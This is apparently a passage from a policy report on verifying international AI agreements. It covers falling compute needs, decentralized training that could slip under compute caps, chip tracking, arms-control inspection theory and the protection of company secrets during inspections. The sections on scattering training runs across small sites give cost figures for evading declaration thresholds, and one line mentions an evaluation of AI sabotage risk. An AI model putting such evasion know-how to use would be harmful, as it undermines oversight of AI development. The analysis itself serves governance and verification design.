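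Other gains may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If this pattern holds, a small secret project gains less from new methods than a frontier developer, and a cap on compute would itself slow progress. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger.

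The time until a task needs only a tenth or a hundredth of the hardware follows from the yearly reduction:

years = log(chips needed now ÷ chips needed later) ÷ log(yearly reduction).

If the number of chips needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips now will need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four.

| Yearly reduction | From 10,000 chips to 1,000 | From 10,000 chips to 100 |
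|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

The slowest rate comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) and applies to a world in which an agreement restricts AI research. Nobody has tried such restrictions, so the rate is an assumption about how well they would work.

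At the threefold rate, a project that now needs a building that satellites could probably find would fit into a shipping container in about four years. Its cost would fall even faster, because chips also improve. At the $45,000 each used earlier, 10,000 H100-equivalents cost $450 million. If the computing required falls threefold each year and computing per dollar rises 49 percent each year, the same result would cost about $1.1 million after four years.

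A chemical arsenal requires tons of ingredients, but there is no known physical minimum for the compute needed for a given AI ability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits based on compute to become unworkable at some point if methods keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

### Why training normally needs fast connections

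A violator could also try to spread a large training run over many small sites. Until recently, slow connections ruled this out.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of data. It calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error on that part. The groups exchange these results, average them and update all the copies before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that chips may need to update one another several times a second.

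Inside a data center this is routine, but over a home internet connection it would be hopeless. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. Sending and receiving a 32-bit number for each one at 60 million bits a second takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The model's training involved about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take around 5,000 years, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates.

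In 2023 Google researchers published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy separately on its own data, for as many as 500 updates.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their weights.
4. They average the changes, apply the average to every copy and begin again.

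If the sites make 500 updates between exchanges, they send 500 times less data. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten. Developers can shorten this further by compressing the data and continuing to train during the exchange.

Training across many sites is less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center to train an equally good model. Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the model each can hold.

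### How large have scattered runs become?

The largest published DiLoCo-based training run that Rahman lists produced Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it over the internet using 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and it performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its training compute was about half the lowest cap proposed for an AI agreement and about a thousandth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists.

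The computing power used in decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year, faster than at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the projects would have to gather an enormous number of chips. For comparison, it notes that Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. It also notes that the Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

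Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale but will not catch up with the frontier this decade. This is less reassuring for a fixed cap on training compute than for a rule about the leading developers, because a network the size of Folding@home could already exceed a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and one the size of Bitcoin's could exceed all the proposed limits.

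Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many locations than the main training, because most of the chips only generate answers and rarely need to exchange data. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. In a later comparison, INTELLECT-2 appeared to be worse than the model it started from, though spreading out the work may not have been the cause.

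### A few linked sites or thousands of scattered ones

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse distributed training with decentralized training. In their usage, distributed training means that one organization coordinates several distant groups of chips, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors provide the chips and nobody is in charge.

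Inspecting linked data centers is mostly a matter of keeping records, since each site is large and has a known owner. A fully decentralized network would be harder to control. New machines could join a training run without anyone's approval, and the run would continue if some dropped out. There would be no operator whom inspectors could question or order to stop. No network had reached that point by July 2025, though several startups were working toward it. These startups recruit contributors openly, so inspectors could easily learn that such a run existed.

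A government or company that secretly trained AI across many small sites would be hard to detect, because the sites would be as inconspicuous as those of volunteers and nobody would advertise the training. Kryś and colleagues would call this distributed training because one organization controls it.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, examined what it would take to exceed various limits within about two years if every site stayed below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which MIRI's draft agreement requires a cluster to be declared. He assumed ordinary internet connections. The last column of the table shows how much compute an efficient run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

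| Limit exceeded | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

Two permitted clusters are enough to break the lowest limit, so a developer would hardly need to scatter the training. A medium-sized company could also break a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. Breaking the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would take thousands of sites and billions of dollars, and the model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with about a fifth of the compute. Rahman thinks this somewhat overstates the loss, since developers often choose to train small models for longer than is efficient to make them cheaper to run.

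He concludes that scattered training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold. His figures don't support this for the two proposals that set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>, because his largest case is ten times smaller. Going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> multiplied the cost by more than 100. Even if going to 10<sup>27</sup> multiplied it by only ten, the hardware would cost $38 billion.

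The larger figures are also uncertain. Rahman based his estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. He also assumed that a violator could find enough good training data and keep the project secret for two years. But methods are improving, and Covenant-72B did better than his original model had predicted.

### What exposes a scattered project

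Every additional site needs someone to buy, install and repair equipment, so a project with thousands of sites would employ far more people than one data center. Any of them could report it. Rahman therefore recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would also pay whistleblowers who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman rates such programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against governments, because another country may be unable to reward or protect their staff.

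Scattering also takes more chips. The 4,706 sites in his largest case would hold about 75,000 chips, while a single hidden data center would need only about 8,000 H100s to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, as calculated earlier. Inspectors with a chip registry would be looking for about nine times as many missing chips. The registry works equally well whether the chips are in one building or thousands, but it would have to be very accurate, since smugglers have probably brought more than 75,000 H100s into China alone.

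Large purchases also leave financial records, and a challenge inspection of one site could yield evidence about the others. Scattered sites exchange more data with the outside world during training than a single data center does, but Rahman judges that monitoring internet traffic would rarely reveal them, because the content is encrypted and the volume can be unremarkable.

He also proposes counting memory as well as computing speed when deciding which clusters a party must declare. A violator would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about 50% more. Violations would still be possible, but whistleblowers and investigators would have more to find.

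### Which rules would keep working?

Rules for the leading developers should remain verifiable for years. If every model near the frontier must pass a test before release, inspectors need to find only the sites with the most computing power. Those sites are getting bigger, and linking them together would not hide them. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead even if training across scattered sites improves, because they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips.

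A high fixed cap on compute would also stay verifiable for some time, but it would prevent less and less. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model without reaching the cap, though they do not help anyone perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a smaller building. To keep preventing the same level of ability while the compute needed for it fell threefold a year, governments would have to lower a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup> after about two years, 10<sup>25</sup> after four and 10<sup>24</sup> after six, a limit that a few dozen chips can break.

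A ban on models above a fixed level of ability therefore becomes harder to verify every year. Governments could slow this by restricting research on more efficient training, and Barnett thinks they would need to if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting many of them in secret. But Barnett adds that restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

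Chip tracking should stay useful for longer than satellite surveillance, as long as chipmaking stays in a few factories. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so losing the same percentage of chips each year would mean losing more computing power each time.

Secure meters inside the chips could help, but they may come too late for some rules. The estimate Ansari cites implies they would be widespread in five and a half to eight years. If the hardware needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would by then take 2 to 24. At the slower rate Rahman assumes under research restrictions, it would still take about 400 to 1,100.

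## Would governments and companies let inspectors in?

Inspectors can count cooling towers in satellite images, but they need permission to fit meters to servers, examine training records or repeat part of a training run. Chemical companies accepted comparably intrusive inspections under the chemical weapons ban and helped write the rules for them, while American drug companies resisted proposed inspections under the biological weapons ban. AI companies have the same reasons to refuse as the drug companies, since their most valuable secrets are new and easy to copy. Some AI companies have begun to accept outside evaluators anyway, but mostly ones they choose themselves.

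### Why governments can limit some dual-use technologies

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet governments have agreed to limit only some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties it calls distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the equipment looks, whether engineers develop both versions in the same way, where armed forces deploy theirs, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. When military and civilian versions look alike, a government can break an agreement without hiding the equipment, and only good intelligence or close inspection is likely to catch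 it.

Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines what else inspectors might learn. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory isn't making armed drones might also find a weak point that many military drones share, or a new power system that a foreign manufacturer would like to copy.

Combining the two properties gives four categories.

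| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections are risky but mostly unnecessary, so governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see (warships, aircraft) |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Inspections are necessary, and governments can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone", where inspections are necessary but too risky (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970) |

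Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five of these changed over time and count twice, which makes 29 cases. They graded 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. This record is less impressive than it looks, because they graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, although their table of results lists no attempt to negotiate limits on them.

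The best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight, so the Americans asked to inspect both programs, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

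Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. Early ones had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, so they could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to verify a ban could reveal too much about American satellites.

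Even these cases have other explanations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the missile agreements to better surveillance, which let each country check the other without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets became easier to tell apart regardless of how good the surveillance was. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

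### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much?

Coe and Vaynman also built a mathematical model of the conflict between catching cheats and protecting secrets. In the model, one government could secretly build weapons, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but reveal too little to tempt the inspecting government to break the agreement and use what it has learned, for example to plan an attack.

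Leaving out their discounting of future gains, a government will not cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the government can gain from the agreement compared with having none. G is how much better off the government would be with the weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

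Suppose, in arbitrary units, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so inspections need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the work. If the host will accept only inspections with at most a 30 percent chance of detecting it, the two governments can't reach a deal, even though both would benefit from one.

Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in several past negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they might expose its weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which their spies could count without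 inspectors.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could accept nearly perfect monitoring without risk. This suggests that for AI, an inspection method that hides everything irrelevant to compliance could help an agreement more than a better detector.

But in the model, building weapons is only a burden, which both governments would like to avoid. Developing AI also earns money and supports research. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe point out that competition over technologies such as semiconductors can benefit both sides, which gives governments little reason to seek limits. Keeping inspections perfectly confidential would not persuade a government that did not want an agreement.

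### The same scores for chemistry and biology

The contrast between the CWC and the BWC is a good test of Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because they give chemistry and modern biology identical scores. In both fields, military and civilian work look alike, the weapons have few military uses, and the technology has many civilian uses. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry in the category where governments can tolerate inspections, and biology since 1953 in the "dead zone", where they can't.

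According to the appendix, when a technology has few military uses but many civilian ones, its category depends on whether military or commercial secrets mattered more in the actual debate. The armed forces saw benefits and few risks in chemical inspections. Chemical companies worried about their secrets, but governments already regulated them closely, and by the 1990s the technology was old enough that rivals had little to learn. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and strongly opposed inspections.

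This is circular as a prediction, because Vaynman and Volpe choose the category by studying the debate and then use the category to predict how the debate ends. They generally assume that governments care most about military secrets, with economic ones close behind. Applied consistently, this assumption would put biology in the same category as chemistry and predict inspections for both. The only other technology they score as having few military and many civilian uses is the airship, and they group it with widely used technologies.

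Commercial secrets also can't be the main reason the BWC left out inspectors. According to the paper itself, the uses of biotechnology multiplied only after scientists learned to modify genes in 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature. The appendix gives better reasons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and the United States saw little military value in biological weapons. Commercial secrets mattered more by 2001, although Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided American policy.

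The theory therefore describes the difference between the two treaties more than it explains it. But the reasons in the appendix are useful even without the theory, because negotiators can check in advance how new an industry's secrets are and whether its companies are used to inspectors.

### What chemical and drug companies stood to lose

The chemical industry joined the negotiations after governments had settled the main principle, that inspections would be mandatory. Western governments had insisted on this, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work. Companies that already dealt with domestic inspectors helped the negotiators draft the procedures.

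When the US Senate was considering the Chemical Weapons Convention, Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, testified in favor of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* quotes him as saying that his members had at first shared many of the critics' concerns, especially about proprietary information. He said they had then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping and tested them "over and over again".

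The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* puts the number of companies most likely to face routine inspections at only about 140, many of them members of Webber's association. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warns that as many as 8,000 American companies might have to file new reports, and that most of those affected did not know what the treaty would mean for them. It also cites government-sponsored trial inspections as evidence that companies would lose secrets, and objects to searches without a warrant. The association's support therefore reflects the views of the companies with the most at stake, but not necessarily those of thousands of smaller ones.

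Chemical companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with nonmembers. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber put the possible loss at hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. The industry exported $60 billion in goods, so even a $900 million loss would have been only 1.5 percent of exports. The companies may also have wanted to improve their public image. Producing Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, had damaged it, and publicly opposing a ban on poison gas would have damaged it further.

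Drug companies had more to fear from inspectors and less to gain. PhRMA, their American trade association, worried mainly about the loss of confidential business information, unwarranted damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulations. It wanted any inspection system to respect due process and the presumption of innocence, and it resisted routine visits.

A drug company can spend years developing a production strain, and a visitor who carried off a few living cells could regrow it. A new drug earns most of its money while competitors can't copy it. By contrast, someone who learns how a chemical company makes a decades-old flame retardant still has to build a plant and compete on price. Visits could also harm a drug company's reputation, since patients might hear only that inspectors had come to look for germ weapons.

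The protocol offered drug companies little in return. Its trade rules were only guidelines, so a company would not clearly lose sales if its government refused to join. Drug companies were as used to inspectors as chemical companies were, since regulators regularly visited drug factories. The two industries differed more in the value of their secrets and in the sales they could lose if their governments stayed out of the treaty.

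### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need to see how the systems work. They expect governments to refuse this access. Armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that governments will fear even a limited view of one algorithm could reveal something about many other products and weapons.

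Their 24 cases do not test this directly. They score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but leave them out because neither is a weapon. They acknowledge that counting such technologies as arms control failures would exaggerate technology's effect, since governments have never seriously considered limiting them.

The prediction also applies better to some rules than to others. To verify a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to find out what each model is for. A cap on training compute would apply to every developer, so inspectors would need to know only how much compute was used to train each model. A required test before release would also cover all frontier models. Governments can therefore avoid much of the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses by writing rules that apply to both.

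Access to a site does not help if the rule is hard to apply. After the First World War, the victors forced Germany to accept inspectors, who had to tell ordinary machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian goods and weapons. The company Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behavior instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons. It banned their use in war, which victims could see, but let countries make and store them. An AI agreement could similarly forbid certain attacks without sending inspectors into data centers. But other governments could respond only after an attack, which would be too late if the harm were irreversible.

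### What an inspector could steal

Even under a rule that ignores a model's purpose, inspectors have to get close to valuable information. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, training data and user data among the secrets that could leak during inspections.

| Secret | How it could leave the building | What the owner could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | On a portable drive | The product of the whole training run |
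| Training methods | In an inspector's memory | Its lead over competitors |
| Customers' data | In copied records | Customers' trust, and perhaps lawsuits |
| Military uses | In records of who used which chips and when | Secrecy about operations, and about which sites an enemy should attack |

Weights and methods resemble a drug company's production strain, because a thief has to take very little to reproduce something that was expensive to develop. Methods are in one respect harder to protect than strains, because a guard can search an inspector for a vial or a drive but not for an idea that takes two sentences to explain.

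A leaked training method could also damage the agreement. If it let a rival reach the same ability with half the compute, the rival could build a more dangerous model than the cap was meant to allow, either without exceeding the cap or at a smaller site than it would have needed before. Governments that want to slow AI development therefore have their own reason to keep inspectors from learning too much.

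Military work makes the problem worse. A nuclear inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which Vaynman and Volpe think is one reason governments accepted nuclear inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they did not mention wider military risks. But a large data center could serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day, so an inspector who examined all its workloads might learn about all three.

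### Inspections that answer yes or no

One way to protect these secrets is to tell the inspector only whether the owner has passed a check. The OPCW does something similar with software that reports only matches with known weapons chemicals. The coded challenges that Belfield suggests sending to random chips would also reveal whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

If inspectors re-ran part of a declared training run, the computer they used could likewise report only whether the result matched. It would stay at the site so that inspectors could not take the owner's files away.

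A yes or no answer carries one bit of information, so 300 checks would give an inspector at most 300 bits. A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through the answers alone would take about 27 billion such inspections.

An answer can still reveal a lot if the inspector can choose the question. With twenty well-chosen yes or no questions, an inspector could pick out one possibility from a million, which might be enough to identify a secret training method. Both sides would have to agree on the questions in advance and prevent inspectors from adding others.

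Failed checks are harder to handle. If the computer finds a mismatch, the owner may have cheated, or someone may have loaded the wrong file. The inspectors can't tell which from the result alone, so an honest owner might have to reveal its secrets to clear itself. Mahley had the same worry about accused drug companies. Methods that reproduce a training run exactly would make innocent mismatches less common, but the two sides would still need a procedure for resolving any that occurred.

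Each side would also have to trust a machine that the other could have tampered with. The owner would fear a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would fear that someone had rigged the machine to approve anything.

Such checks suit a compute cap or a required test, because the inspector can ask a precise question about a particular file or run. They would do little to enforce a ban on certain research, since someone would have to read what the researchers wrote and judge what they were trying to do. The conflict between catching cheats and protecting secrets may be about as severe for that ban as it was for biological weapons.

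### Access that AI companies have already given

AI companies already work with some outside evaluators. In 2025 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, reviewed a report by the American company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see. That may be acceptable for a voluntary assessment, but a government deciding whether a rival had broken a treaty would want more than an evaluator's word. The OPCW sends portions of disputed samples to several laboratories, and an AI inspectorate would need some equivalent that did not spread the secrets further.

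Companies' public promises also leave them a lot of discretion. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these, companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", so each company decides how much outside testing is appropriate. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of promises to invest in safety and have suppressed whistleblowers.

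Governments can demand more than companies volunteer. According to Belfield, American companies in 2024 had to tell their government about frontier training runs and large data centers and share the results of their own safety tests. He expected independent testers to join in later and to need access to the models, perhaps including the weights. But the rules depended on an executive order, which President Trump revoked when he took office in January 2025.

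None of these steps goes as far as MIRI's draft agreement, which would put American and Chinese inspectors at the same training sites. An evaluator from a company's own country can go to prison for stealing secrets, while a foreign inspector may have diplomatic protection and a government that would welcome the information. American chemical companies accepted foreign inspectors, but only after years of dealing with domestic ones. Evaluators inside American AI companies could give the industry similar experience and a chance to test confidential methods before it had to admit foreign inspectors.

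### China's position and what could change it

There is less evidence about what access China would allow. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China had committed to setting up an AI safety institute. The institute could test models, but setting it up would not oblige China to admit foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that China had retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. American lawmakers had backed away from strict rules for a similar reason, fearing that China would take the lead.

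Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that China would risk more by admitting inspectors than the United States would. They argue that inspectors reveal less in a country where civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on them. In a more secretive country, an inspector might also learn about the economy, corruption or divisions within the government. The difference would shrink if American data centers did more military work.

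Governments could penalize refusal, as the CWC did with its trade restrictions. Belfield's plan to limit chip imports to countries that accept oversight would put more pressure on countries that depend on imports than on a country that could make its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a reward for sellers. If inspectors could verify how customers abroad used their chips, the United States could relax some export bans, and American companies could sell more.

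Political changes could also make governments more willing to let inspectors in. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to a summary by the New Books Network, argues that a change of leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control between rivals. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, might lead to rapid cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Governments might then agree to inspections within months, but inspectors could use confidential methods only if engineers had already spent years building and testing them.
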